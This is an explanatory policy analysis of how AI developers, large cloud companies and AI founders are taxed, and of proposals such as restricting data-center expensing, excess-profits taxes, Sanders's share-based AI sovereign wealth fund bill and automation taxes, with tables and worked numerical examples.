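According to *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper by Ramzanali (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Anthropic's filings for its planned stock market listing show an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, despite an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It had another operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

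Over the nine months, Anthropic lost $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. Ramzanali is right that the company is unprofitable, but the loss is narrow. The third-quarter loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation matching program, without which Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion that quarter.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half. Most of it came from a change in the value of notes that convert into shares (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). Companies generally can't deduct such changes, so the loss won't offset years of taxable profit. The operating result is a better guide to what Anthropic owes, but it isn't taxable profit either. For example, companies deduct stock pay at its value when employees collect it, which can be far more than the expense they reported to investors.

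Past losses will reduce Anthropic's tax once it has a taxable profit. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026), in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, explain that a company can carry losses forward indefinitely but can use them to offset only 80 percent of its taxable income each year. If Anthropic had a taxable profit of $4 billion, it could deduct up to $3.2 billion of past losses and would pay 21 percent of the remaining $800 million, or $168 million. A developer therefore owes some tax in its first profitable year, unless other deductions or credits eliminate it.

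OpenAI is much further from that point. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to press reports of its audited results cited in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. xAI is part of SpaceX, and companies in the same group usually file one tax return, so xAI's losses could also reduce the tax on SpaceX's other profits.

Ramzanali's list leaves out Google, which develops the Gemini models and is very profitable. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid about $11 billion in federal income tax for 2025. The claim holds for developers that depend on investors' money, but not for every leading developer.

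### Profits at the largest technology companies

Much of what the developers spend becomes revenue for larger companies. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, capefearadvisors reports. Government tax revenue from AI therefore depends heavily on what Microsoft and its rivals pay. The figures below come from *Corporate Tax Avoidance*, a database by the left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP).

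| Company | US profit, 2025 | Federal income tax, share of profit | Saving compared with a 21% rate | Largest tax break listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | $144.4 billion | 7.9% | $19.0 billion | Low rate on certain export income, $3.9 billion |
| Microsoft | $100.9 billion | 2.4% | $18.7 billion | Early deductions for equipment, $12 billion |
| Amazon | $89.0 billion | 1.4% | $17.5 billion | Early deductions for equipment, $6.5 billion |
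| Meta | $79.4 billion | 3.6% | $13.9 billion | Early deductions for research, $12.6 billion |

Together the four paid about $18 billion on $414 billion of profit, a rate of 4.3 percent. By comparison, the 706 profitable corporations in ITEP's *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts* (2026) paid an average of 10.4 percent. Amazon's bill fell from $9 billion in 2024 to $1.2 billion in 2025, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted by Thomson Reuters. In *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*, Faler (2026) names AI spending as a big reason for the nationwide drop in corporate tax.

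The four companies will pay some of this tax later. The tax breaks ITEP lists for them total about $68 billion, and about two-thirds of that comes from deducting equipment and research costs sooner. Part of the research saving is a one-time catch-up, because the 2025 tax law in effect let companies claim deductions that an earlier law had made them postpone. The remaining third is mostly a permanent saving and comes from research credits, deductions for stock options and the low rate on export income.

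The timing of deductions can greatly distort a single year's tax rate. Suppose a cloud company earns $100 billion a year before the cost of its servers, which last five years. For years it bought $20 billion of servers annually, and now it buys $50 billion. In its accounts, the company spreads the cost of servers over their five-year lives, so this year it records a cost of $26 billion and a profit of $74 billion. If its tax deductions instead cover all purchases in the year it makes them, it deducts $50 billion and pays $10.5 billion in tax, which is 14 percent of its reported profit.

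If the company keeps buying $50 billion of servers a year, its reported profit falls to $50 billion by the fifth year. Its tax is still $10.5 billion, which is now the full 21 percent of its profit. If it then cuts its purchases to $20 billion, the tax rises to $16.8 billion, or 30 percent of that year's profit. ITEP's rates for 2025 come from the first stage of this cycle, when spending is growing fast. But the government may wait a long time for the later stages. Goldman Sachs expects a few of the largest cloud companies to invest $581 billion in 2026. Wamhoff and Gardner compare the postponed tax to an interest-free loan that a growing company can keep renewing.

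Congress created a minimum tax to prevent such low rates. It equals 15 percent of the profits that the largest corporations report to shareholders, which would be about $62 billion on the US profits of these four companies. But Congress made exceptions for expensing and similar deductions. Meta said the tax would still cost it about $16 billion of its savings under the 2025 law. The Treasury has since proposed a rule that may give Meta most of that back.

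The rates in the table also leave out profits that companies book abroad. A developer could transfer the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which would collect the license fees. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) expect AI companies to use tax havens, as older technology companies have. They point to bills from Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Bernie Sanders that would raise US tax on profits that foreign governments tax lightly.

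### A higher corporate rate, or fewer deductions

Based on fiscal 2026 receipts, each percentage point added to the corporate tax rate would raise about $18 billion a year if companies didn't change their behavior. Raising the rate from 21 to 28 percent would bring in about $127 billion a year, or less if companies responded by investing less or moving profits abroad.

A higher rate would have little immediate effect on the companies in the table. If Amazon had kept the same deductions and research credit in 2025, a 28 percent rate would have raised its tax from $1.2 billion to about $2.5 billion, still less than 3 percent of its US profit. The increase would matter more later, because Amazon would have deducted the cost of its servers when the rate was 21 percent and would owe 28 percent on the income they produced.

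Two Democratic senators have proposed restricting the deductions for data centers. Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would end bonus depreciation for equipment in AI data centers, requiring companies to spread the deductions over several years. The bill covers data centers that do at least 20 percent AI work, but exempts buildings with a high environmental rating (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, 2026, *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*).

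These three Tax Foundation analysts estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion between 2027 and 2036, about $26 billion of it in the first four years. From 2034 the bill would lose money, because companies would be taking the deductions it had made them postpone. As in the server example, the government would mostly collect the same tax sooner. The estimate ranges from $17.5 billion to $46.6 billion, depending on how many data centers the bill covers. Even the top of that range is less than 3 percent of the government's fiscal 2026 deficit.

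Ron Wyden's plan, set out in the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), would go further by ending bonus depreciation for new data centers, along with two tax breaks for real estate investors. It would also charge data center operators a "low single-digit" percentage of their revenue. The staff argue that demand is so strong that companies will build data centers without incentives.

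The revenue charge would reach AI spending that the corporate tax misses, because an operator would owe it even in a year without profit. It could also be very heavy for companies with low profit margins. Lautz and colleagues point out that a 4 percent tax on revenue takes 40 percent of the profit of a company that earns $10 on every $100 in sales, and twice the profit of one that earns $2. Operators would probably try to pass the charge on to developers. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, according to Tully, so a 3 percent charge passed on in full would have cost it about $168 million.

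Instead of ending expensing, Congress could limit the interest deductions that favor machines bought on credit. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* (2026) warns that the subsidy for borrowing encourages companies to finance data centers with debt and adds to financial risk. Wamhoff and colleagues would also sharply limit interest deductions, and say that even many supporters of expensing see a problem in combining it with interest deductions.

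### What a founder owes on $1 billion of gains

Many owners of AI companies hold most of their wealth in shares that have risen in value without producing taxable income. Tully reports that Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion when it listed, although it was still making losses. The tax on such wealth depends on whether and when the owners sell.

Suppose a founder's shares cost her almost nothing and are now worth $1 billion. If she sells, she pays the top capital gains rate of 23.8 percent, including the surtax on investment income. At ordinary income tax rates, she would pay 40.8 percent. If she keeps the shares until she dies, nobody owes income tax on the gain. Under a rule called step-up in basis, the law resets the shares' purchase price, or "basis", to their value at her death, so her heirs could sell them the next day without a taxable gain.

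The estate tax still applies. For deaths in 2026, it takes 40 percent of what a person leaves above $15 million. The table assumes that she has no other wealth, doesn't use trusts or charitable gifts to reduce the tax, and dies soon after making her choice.

| The founder's choice | Income tax | Estate tax | Left for heirs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sells at today's rate | $238 million | $299 million | $463 million |
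| Sells at ordinary rates | $408 million | $231 million | $361 million |
| Holds until death | $0 | $394 million | $606 million |
| Holds until death, if Congress ended step-up | $237 million | $299 million | $464 million |

Holding the shares leaves her heirs $143 million better off than selling at today's rate. They gain less than the $238 million of income tax she avoids because that money stays in her estate, where it is taxed at 40 percent. A fortune this large goes entirely untaxed only if the family also avoids the estate tax, though critics of step-up sometimes write as if it always did. The critics are right about someone with $10 million in gains and nothing else, because her whole estate is below the $15 million estate tax threshold.

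She can also live well without selling by borrowing against her shares, since a loan isn't income. The left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues in *Arguments Against Taxing Unrealized Capital Gains of Very Wealthy Fall Flat* that step-up encourages wealthy people to take as much of their income as possible as capital gains and hold the assets for life.

Deferring the tax benefits even an investor who eventually sells. Suppose an investor buys $100 million of shares and they grow by 10 percent a year for 20 years. If he pays 23.8 percent tax on the gain when he sells, he keeps $536 million. If he paid the same rate on each year's gain as it arose, he would keep $434 million. A tax collected only on sale would need a rate of about 42 percent to leave him with $434 million.

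### Options for taxing gains

The simplest change is a higher rate. OpenAI didn't define "the top", but earlier proposals did. Tax Foundation reports that in the 2020 presidential campaign, Joe Biden wanted to tax capital gains at ordinary income rates for people with incomes above $1 million, and Bernie Sanders for those above $250,000. Among later Democratic plans, the total top rate was 33 percent in Kamala Harris's and 44.6 percent in Biden's 2025 budget, according to the Penn Wharton Budget Model (2024). On a sale, the founder would owe $330 million under Harris's plan and $446 million under Biden's.

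Harris's plan also included a higher tax on companies that buy back their own shares and a minimum tax of 25 percent for households worth more than $100 million. *The Kamala Harris Plan for Taxing Capital Income*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, estimated that the package would raise $750 billion to $900 billion over a decade, or $75 billion to $90 billion a year. This is slightly less than the $98 billion a year the government lost in the earlier calculation, in which machines replaced 6 percent of workers and those workers' pay went to owners.

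Owners can delay selling when the capital gains rate rises, so revenue grows by less than the rate does. Moving from 23.8 to 40.8 percent would increase the tax on each sale by 71 percent, but if owners sold 42 percent less, the government would collect no more than before. Step-up makes owners more likely to wait. The founder avoids $238 million of income tax at today's rate by holding until death, and she would avoid $408 million at ordinary rates. A higher rate would therefore raise more revenue if step-up ended.

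Congress could end step-up by treating death as a sale. Biden's 2022 version would have exempted the first $5 million of a person's gains and delayed the tax on businesses that stayed in the family, according to Common Dreams (2022). The last row of the table uses that exemption and assumes that the estate tax applies only to what remains after income tax. The heirs would then get almost the same amount whether she sold her shares or kept them until death, so she would have little tax reason to keep them.

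Khosla wants to tax capital gains under the same brackets as wages, according to Fortune (2026), though some reports describe his plan as one rate for all income, which sounds like a flat tax. He would also exempt people earning under $100,000 from income tax starting in 2030. TechSpot reports his claim that the plan would remove 125 million taxpayers from the rolls at no cost to the government.

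The claim looks doubtful. Taxes on business and investment income make up about a fifth of income tax revenue, or roughly $570 billion in fiscal 2026. If all of that came from capital gains taxed at the top rate, and nobody sold fewer assets in response, taxing those gains at ordinary rates would raise about $405 billion more. That would pay for an average tax cut of $3,250 for 125 million people. But much of the $570 billion comes from business profits that are already taxed at ordinary rates. If only half came from gains and similar income, the average cut would be about $1,600. A single worker earning $40,000 pays $2,620 in income tax and one earning $60,000 pays $5,020, though many of the 125 million owe little or nothing.

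Khosla's plan also needs a rule for people just above the limit. If the exemption disappeared at $100,000, a small raise could cost a single worker $13,170 in tax. Exempting everyone's first $100,000 would avoid this, but higher earners would also save $13,170 and the plan would cost far more. In *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Khosla's claim that people earning more than $10 million pay 40 percent of capital gains taxes. This supports his view that the rich would bear much of the increase, but it also means the budget would depend more on a small group who can choose when to sell their assets.

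Taxing gains as they accrue would stop owners from delaying the tax by not selling. Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would tax the yearly increase in the value of publicly traded shares. Owners of assets that are harder to value could still wait to pay until they sold, but would then owe an extra charge to cancel the benefit of waiting. If Anthropic went public, its founders' shares would be subject to the yearly tax.

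A founder might have to sell part of her company each year to pay a tax on unrealized gains. The government would also need a rule for falling prices. If she paid $238 million on a $1 billion gain and the shares then lost half their value, she would have paid $119 million on gains that no longer existed. Wamhoff and colleagues concede that taxing gains in new ways poses technical and legal problems. They recommend a stronger corporate tax as a backup, since it collects money before profits reach shareholders. Political resistance would also be strong. Lichtenberg notes that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen backed Donald Trump after Biden proposed taxing unrealized gains.

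### Effects on investment and wages

Opponents of these taxes argue that workers end up paying part of them. If a tax lowers the return on new equipment, companies buy less of it, workers produce less per hour, and wages grow more slowly. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Revenue Provisions in the House Ways and Means Reconciliation Bill* projects that the increases in domestic business taxes from Biden's 2020 platform would reduce investment, wages and GDP, while higher taxes on foreign profits would increase investment at home. The whole platform, including its spending and its effects on health, would still raise GDP by 0.8 percent by 2050.

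Estimates of how much of the corporate tax falls on workers vary widely. The Congressional Budget Office assigns about a quarter of it to workers and the rest to owners of capital. A 2018 study by Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch compared wages in German towns that changed their business tax rates with wages in towns that didn't, and put the workers' share at about half. A company can leave a town more easily than it can leave the United States, so the workers' share is probably lower for a national tax.

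Evidence from the 2017 US tax cut suggests that ordinary workers bear little of the corporate tax in the first few years. Patrick Kennedy and colleagues compared corporations that got the cut with similar businesses that pay no corporate tax. Pay rose for executives and the best-paid tenth of employees, with no clear increase for everyone else. The cut could still affect other workers' pay later through investment.

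Who bears a corporate tax also depends on the type of profit it falls on. A higher corporate rate combined with full expensing falls mainly on economic rent, so shareholders bear most of it. Ending expensing raises the cost of new investment, so it is more likely to reduce wages for each dollar collected. Lautz and colleagues expect Warner's bill to shrink the economy by less than 0.05 percent in the long run, but even that small loss would reduce the bill's revenue from $29.9 billion to $18.2 billion over ten years.

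AI may also weaken the usual link between investment and wages. The standard argument assumes that new equipment makes workers more productive, but a company might instead buy servers to do its clerks' work. Taxing the servers could then protect the clerks' pay, at least while they can still compete with the software. The tax would still hurt workers elsewhere if it kept prices higher or discouraged investment in tools that help them.

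Capital gains taxes affect investment less directly than corporate income taxes do. Pension funds and most foreign investors don't pay them, so a large public company can still raise money from investors who are exempt. Start-ups depend more on founders and early investors who would pay, so opponents of a higher rate have a stronger argument there.

### Broad taxes, AI taxes or no change

Gordon and Patel, who prefer broader taxes on capital, argue that a special tax on AI can't both sharply reduce the use of AI and raise a lot of money, because the reduction would leave little to tax. They also worry about a "fiscal illusion", in which voters see a narrow tax and believe Congress has solved a much larger budget problem. They list higher rates on profits and gains, an end to step-up and a wealth tax as options, and mention that many economists prefer a broad tax on consumption. A consumption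 tax would reach the founder's money when she or her heirs spent it, even if they never sold a share.

Wamhoff and colleagues say Congress should at least enact the broad reforms, though they don't rule out adding AI taxes. They wanted most of these changes before AI became an issue, so their case doesn't depend on a forecast about jobs, though skeptics may find that history convenient. Wealthy shareholders can avoid income tax on a railroad's shares in the same way as on an AI company's, and a broad reform doesn't require Congress to define AI.

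In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026), the Tax Foundation's president, Daniel Bunn, and its analyst Alex Muresianu argue that the existing tax system is adequate for AI. They write that taxes on profits, capital gains and property can collect from AI without any new law, although AI companies' share prices don't yet reflect taxable profits. They also argue that a special AI tax would reverse the historical move from tariffs and taxes on particular goods to broader bases such as income. In Loudoun County, Virginia, property tax from the county's many data centers helped lower residents' taxes in 2025.

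Bunn and Muresianu's argument is strongest for the corporate tax. Expensing and past losses delay that tax more than they cancel it, so a developer that earns large profits for years will eventually pay a substantial amount, unless it books the profits abroad. The argument is weaker for capital gains. They write that investors could have taxable gains "if, or when" they sell, but the founder in the example would save $143 million by not selling. Loudoun County's property tax also does not fund Social Security.

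The Tax Foundation and its critics partly agree about subsidies, but they still disagree about whether expensing counts as one. Bunn and Muresianu oppose special tax breaks for data centers, and Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute wants to start by "nixing all the subsidies", as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

Lautz and colleagues add that most of the benefit of a new technology usually spreads through the economy rather than staying with the companies that invented it. They use this to argue against taxing AI more heavily. But the more of the benefit that reaches customers as lower prices, the less profit there is to tax, whether at today's rates or higher ones. A consumption tax would collect more of that benefit if customers spent the savings on other things.

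## Taxing exceptional AI profits

OpenAI did not explain what it meant by "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns". The phrase could refer to a tax on unusually high profits or to a tax that companies pay in shares. It could also cover the "windfall clauses" that Korinek and Lockwood list among possible preparations for advanced AI, in which companies promise in advance to share exceptional returns. The word "sustained" suggests that one good year wouldn't trigger the measure.

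Economists usually start with a tax on economic rent alone (profit above the normal return) because it doesn't discourage investment, as in the earlier server example. But rent is hard to distinguish from other profit.

### Two ways to tax rent

A cash-flow tax falls on the money a company takes in minus the money it spends, including the full price of equipment in the year it is bought. An excess-profits tax falls on profit after depreciation, but exempts a set return on the money still invested in the business.

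Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data center that lasts two years and brings in $800 million a year net of running costs. Its investors need an 8 percent return, and both tax rates are 30 percent. In the last column of the table, $108 received a year later counts as $100 at the start.

| $ million | At the start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Value at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash in or out, before tax | −1,000 | 800 | 800 | 427 |
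| **Cash-flow tax** | −300 | 240 | 240 | 128 |
| Profit after depreciation | 0 | 300 | 300 | – |
| Exempt return, 8% of remaining investment | 0 | 80 | 40 | – |
| **Excess-profits tax** | 0 | 66 | 78 | 128 |

Under the cash-flow tax, the government pays the company $300 million at the start and collects $240 million in each of the next two years. Under the excess-profits tax, the government pays nothing at the start and collects less later. Each tax costs the company $128 million in present value, or 30 percent of its $427 million rent.

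Neither tax should let companies deduct interest, because both already exempt the normal return, and companies pay their lenders out of that return. If this company borrowed the whole $1,000 million at 8 percent and repaid half after a year, deducting interest would cut its tax by another $24 million in the first year and $12 million in the second.

The excess-profits tax matches the cash-flow tax only if Congress exempts the normal return. If Congress exempted a 15 percent return, the excess-profits tax would raise about $100 million instead of $128 million. If it exempted a 5 percent return, the tax would fall on part of the normal return and discourage some investment. A cash-flow tax doesn't require Congress to choose an exempt return.

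A cash-flow tax also avoids the problem of measuring a company's capital. AI developers invest heavily in researchers' pay and in computing for training. If accounting rules treat that spending as a running cost, a developer appears to have little capital, and nearly all its later profit looks excessive.

The drawback is that the government pays first. Refunding 30 percent of OpenAI's $20.9 billion operating loss for 2025 would have cost $6.3 billion. Voters who wanted to tax AI companies might not accept such a refund.

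### Luck, losses and movable profits

Refunds for losses matter because high profit can be compensation for risk. In the earlier example, an investor put $100 into each of ten ventures, and only one succeeded, paying $1,080. A 30 percent excess-profits tax would take $291.60 of that. Without refunds for the nine failures, the investor would have $788.40 left from the original $1,000 and would have done better not to invest.

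Now suppose the government pays each failed venture 30 percent of $108, its $100 loss plus the $8 return it missed. The nine refunds also come to $291.60, so the tax raises nothing, as it should, because the ten ventures together earned only the normal return.

US corporate tax law doesn't pay such refunds, and a company that closes can't use the losses it has carried forward. Microsoft or Alphabet can immediately deduct a failed project's losses from its other profits. An excess-profits tax with the same rules would therefore burden start-ups most, and could protect the large companies whose rents it was meant to tax.

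A tax on AI companies alone would also give them a reason to move profit to businesses the tax doesn't cover. Suppose a company's AI division owes a 30 percent surtax and its cloud division doesn't. If the cloud division charges the AI division $1 billion more for computing, the company saves $300 million in tax without changing its operations.

Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* points out that exceptional profits from AI could go to suppliers or to companies that use AI, rather than to AI developers. An excess-profits tax on all companies would reach chipmakers and AI users without anyone having to define an AI company, but it wouldn't stop companies from moving profits to low-tax countries.

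### What earlier excess-profits taxes did

Governments have taxed excess profits mostly in emergencies. The United States did so in both world wars and the Korean War. In the Second World War, companies could define normal profit as either a set return on their capital or most of their average profit in the late 1930s. The tax rate on profit above that level reached 95 percent. At that rate, a company that wastes a dollar loses only 5 cents of after-tax profit, so it has little reason to control costs.

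The European Union also used past profits as its benchmark in 2022. It required member states to tax fossil fuel companies at least 33 percent on profits more than 20 percent above their 2018 to 2021 average. That benchmark would work badly for OpenAI or Anthropic, which spent years making losses. Almost any profit would count as excess, even if it only repaid investors for those losses.

The windfall profit tax that Congress placed on oil in 1980 applied to the part of each barrel's price above a base price, which avoided the need to measure profit. The tax raised far less than forecast because oil prices dropped, and Congress repealed it in 1988. A similar tax on AI prices would be a risky source of revenue if competition kept making AI cheaper.

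A temporary, unexpected wartime tax can't discourage investments that companies have already made, but companies would factor a permanent AI tax into every later decision. Errors in measuring rent would therefore do more damage under a permanent tax.

### Innovators' gains and workers' losses

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) gives a reason to attempt such a tax anyway. AI can increase inequality by giving innovators a surplus and by changing what workers and other owners of resources earn. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that, under plausible conditions, a government could compensate the losers with taxes that don't distort economic decisions.

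Suppose a worker earns $100 for a job, and an AI system can do it for $40, including a normal return for the innovator. The worker finds another job that pays $70, so she loses $30. If the innovator can still charge $100, it earns a rent of $60, and a 50 percent tax on that rent would cover her whole loss.

If the AI cost $95 instead, the rent would be $5, too little to compensate her even if it were taxed entirely. If competition pushed the price down to $40, customers would gain the $60 and there would be no rent to tax. And if the innovator had taken a large risk for the chance to earn the $60, taxing half of it without refunding failures would lead to fewer attempts. So Korinek and Stiglitz's argument works best for large savings that a company keeps because it has little competition.

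### Taking shares instead of cash

A tax paid in shares avoids much of the difficulty of measuring profit. Share prices already reflect the profits investors expect, so the government doesn't have to calculate economic rent or wait for a company to report taxable income.

*Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, proposes that AI companies make a one-time tax payment in newly issued shares. The professors want the tax to compensate the public for the work that companies used to train AI, help displaced workers, and give the public a say in how the companies behave. New shares reduce the value of existing ones, so the tax would reach foreign investors, such as a Saudi state fund, that the United States can't easily tax directly.

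The professors do not set a rate, but they do not envision a controlling stake. They would prefer that a public fund hold the shares and borrow against them if it needed cash. They also expect owners to sue, arguing that the government is taking their property and must pay fair market value. If the owners won, the government would have to buy the shares, and the tax would raise nothing.

Avi-Yonah (2026) notes in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that the economist Dean Baker suggested years earlier replacing the corporate tax with government shareholdings. Baker reasoned that a government that takes 21 percent of profits and gives relief for losses is already a kind of partner. The comparison is exact under a cash-flow tax, since the government in the data center example pays 30 percent of the cost and gets 30 percent of the income. With a tax paid in shares, it gets the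 income without paying any of the cost.

Without that contribution, a good investment can become unprofitable. The data center costs $1,000 million and is worth $1,427 million. If the government took half the company's shares, the investors would keep $713 million, less than they had spent. With a 50 percent cash-flow tax, they would also keep half the income, but the government would have paid $500 million of the cost.

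### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) write in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that the bill took up their framework. But the bill sets the government's stake at 50 percent. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the government, since issuing 50 would give the government only a third.

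The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from large AI models, AI data centers, AI computing equipment or advanced robots. A company that crossed that threshold would go from owing nothing to owing half its shares. Companies that also have other businesses would get 90 days to separate them from their AI operations, which is very little time to divide a company like Alphabet.

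Companies would owe this tax again whenever they issued shares, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. For each new share that a company sold to investors or gave to employees, it would have to give the government another. If a company sold shares to raise $100 million for a project, the government would get half of whatever value the project added, and the new investors would need $100 million of the rest. The existing owners would gain only if the project was worth more than $200 million, compared with $100 million if the company borrowed the money. The bill would therefore push AI companies toward debt, and it would do the most harm to young companies that can't borrow.

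The Center Square reports that analysts expect Sanders's bill to drive AI companies abroad. But under the bill, a company that moved its legal home overseas would generally still count as American if its old shareholders kept most of the stock, unless it had substantial business in its new country. The rule wouldn't affect a developer that started abroad.

### Where the fund's money would come from

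*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, bases its $7 trillion estimate on current share prices. The fund could pay out 5 percent of its value a year, or $350 billion. That is enough for about $1,000 per person and nearly as much as the corporate tax raised in fiscal 2026. The bill lists direct payments, health care, education and housing as uses but doesn't mention Social Security, so Congress would still have to replace any payroll tax revenue lost to AI.

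Shares in companies that don't pay dividends produce no cash. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, the fund would own $1 trillion of it and would seek $50 billion a year in dividends. Private shareholders would get the same dividend per share, so Anthropic would have to pay out $100 billion a year, three times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

The bill says that payouts must not require the fund to sell shares. The fund could borrow to make them, but if share prices stayed flat, ten years of payouts would leave it with debts equal to half its value, before interest. Avi-Yonah warns that if the government sold shares instead, it might eventually have no revenue left. Selling 5 percent of the shares each year would reduce a 50 percent stake to about 30 percent after ten years, and the government would lose voting power as the stake shrank. But if the share price rose by 8 percent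 a year, the remaining shares would be worth about 29 percent more than the original stake.

The senator's office also says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses if share prices fell. This is true only in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The fund would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and its payments to the public would shrink.

### How the government would vote

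A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as its stake allowed. With half the votes, it could block any decision that needed a majority. Coy, in *Everyone Wants to Tax A.I*, asks how a public fund should vote when investors' interests conflict with the public's. Sanders would require directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the company's solvency, even at shareholders' expense. Investors would probably pay less for shares in such a company, so the fund might be worth much less than $7 trillion.

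American Action Forum objects that the same commission would have directors at competing companies. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, but all its directors would have the same goals, and the group doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. Avi-Yonah would give the government more control than Bearer-Friend and Polcz would. He thinks the main benefit of public ownership is the power to regulate, and he wants the government to hold a "golden share", which carries special control rights. But a government doesn't need half of a company's profits to get those rights, so his argument supports regulation better than it supports a 50 percent tax.

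Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged in June that the U.S. Senate bill, S. 4825, was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Polcz and Bearer-Friend say public co-ownership of AI now has "bipartisan consensus", which is too strong. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* opposes milder versions as well.

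### OpenAI's public wealth fund

In its April paper, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and the broader economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Decoder notes that OpenAI left the financing to policymakers and AI companies. As written, the proposal would allow the money to come from any of the taxes above, from borrowing or from donated shares.

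Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the government 5 percent of the company. OpenAI hoped other developers would give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* says none had indicated that it would.

| Plan | How the public gets its stake | Size of stake | What the public receives |
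| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz | One-time tax in shares | Less than control, rate left open | Dividends or borrowed money, and a say in decisions |
| Sanders's bill | Tax in shares, repeated on new issues | 50% | Up to 5% of the fund's value a year, and half the votes |
| OpenAI's reported offer | Voluntary gift of shares | 5% | Not settled |
| OpenAI's wealth fund | Not specified | Not specified | Investment returns, paid to citizens |

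At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $42.6 billion. Paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each American about $6. Even if every company covered by Sanders's estimate gave a 5 percent stake, the payout would be only about $100 per American. A gift of this size would be far less likely than Sanders's bill to discourage investment, but it would do little to replace lost wages or tax revenue.

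It could still affect regulation. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. A fund invested across the economy would have less reason to favor one developer and would also gain if AI profits went to suppliers or users.

Buying such a broad portfolio takes money and time. If Congress put $100 billion a year into the fund and it earned 5 percent, it would hold about $1.26 trillion after ten years and could then pay each American about $185 a year. Until then, the $100 billion a year would have to come from higher taxes, spending cuts or more borrowing, and none of it would be available for Social Security.

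## Taxes tied to automated labor

A tax on automation could raise money years before AI developers had profits to tax. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, argues in *The American Prospect* that his proposed AI tax would work even if employers dismissed workers before AI companies turned a profit. OpenAI's phrase "taxes related to automated labor" could cover his plan and many others. Ramzanali lists four taxes that employers would pay for automating, 12 on data centers and chips, and several on AI products, including one on tokens.

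### What counts as automated labor

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025) defines AI as computer systems that do complex tasks "normally requiring human reasoning, decision-making, and creativity". It defines automation as technology that can do repetitive or mechanical tasks. Those definitions work in a report, but a tax law has to settle hard cases, and three are especially useful:

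- A company keeps its accounts in a spreadsheet, which does arithmetic that clerks once did by hand.
- A company buys an AI tool that lets eight people do the work of ten, and it lays off nobody.
- A new firm uses AI for everything and has never hired anyone.

| What triggers the tax | Spreadsheet | AI tool, no layoffs | Firm that never hired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A machine does work that people could do | Taxed | Taxed | Taxed |
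| A worker loses her job to a machine | Not taxed | Not taxed | Not taxed |
| Payroll is low compared with sales | Taxed if it raised sales per worker | Taxed once sales rise or staff leave | Taxed most |
| The company pays for AI | Not taxed, unless it has AI features | Taxed | Taxed |

The first trigger, which is close to the definitions from Sanders's office, would tax almost all software. The second would tax none of the three firms, even though one of them, the firm without employees, is the purest example of automated labor. The third would also tax an oil refinery, which had few workers relative to its sales long before AI, and a hotel that hires its cleaners through a contractor.

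Paying for AI is the most practical trigger for the tax, but the tax would then apply whether or not anyone lost work. A hospital that buys AI to read more scans with the same staff would pay at the same rate as an insurer that buys it to replace clerks. AI is also hard to distinguish from other software, since spreadsheets now come with AI features. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, expect companies to relabel their systems or make small design changes to stay just outside any legal definition.

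One solution they consider is to tax whatever companies market as AI. That would be easy to administer and might discourage exaggerated advertising, but an established supplier could easily avoid the tax by no longer using the term.

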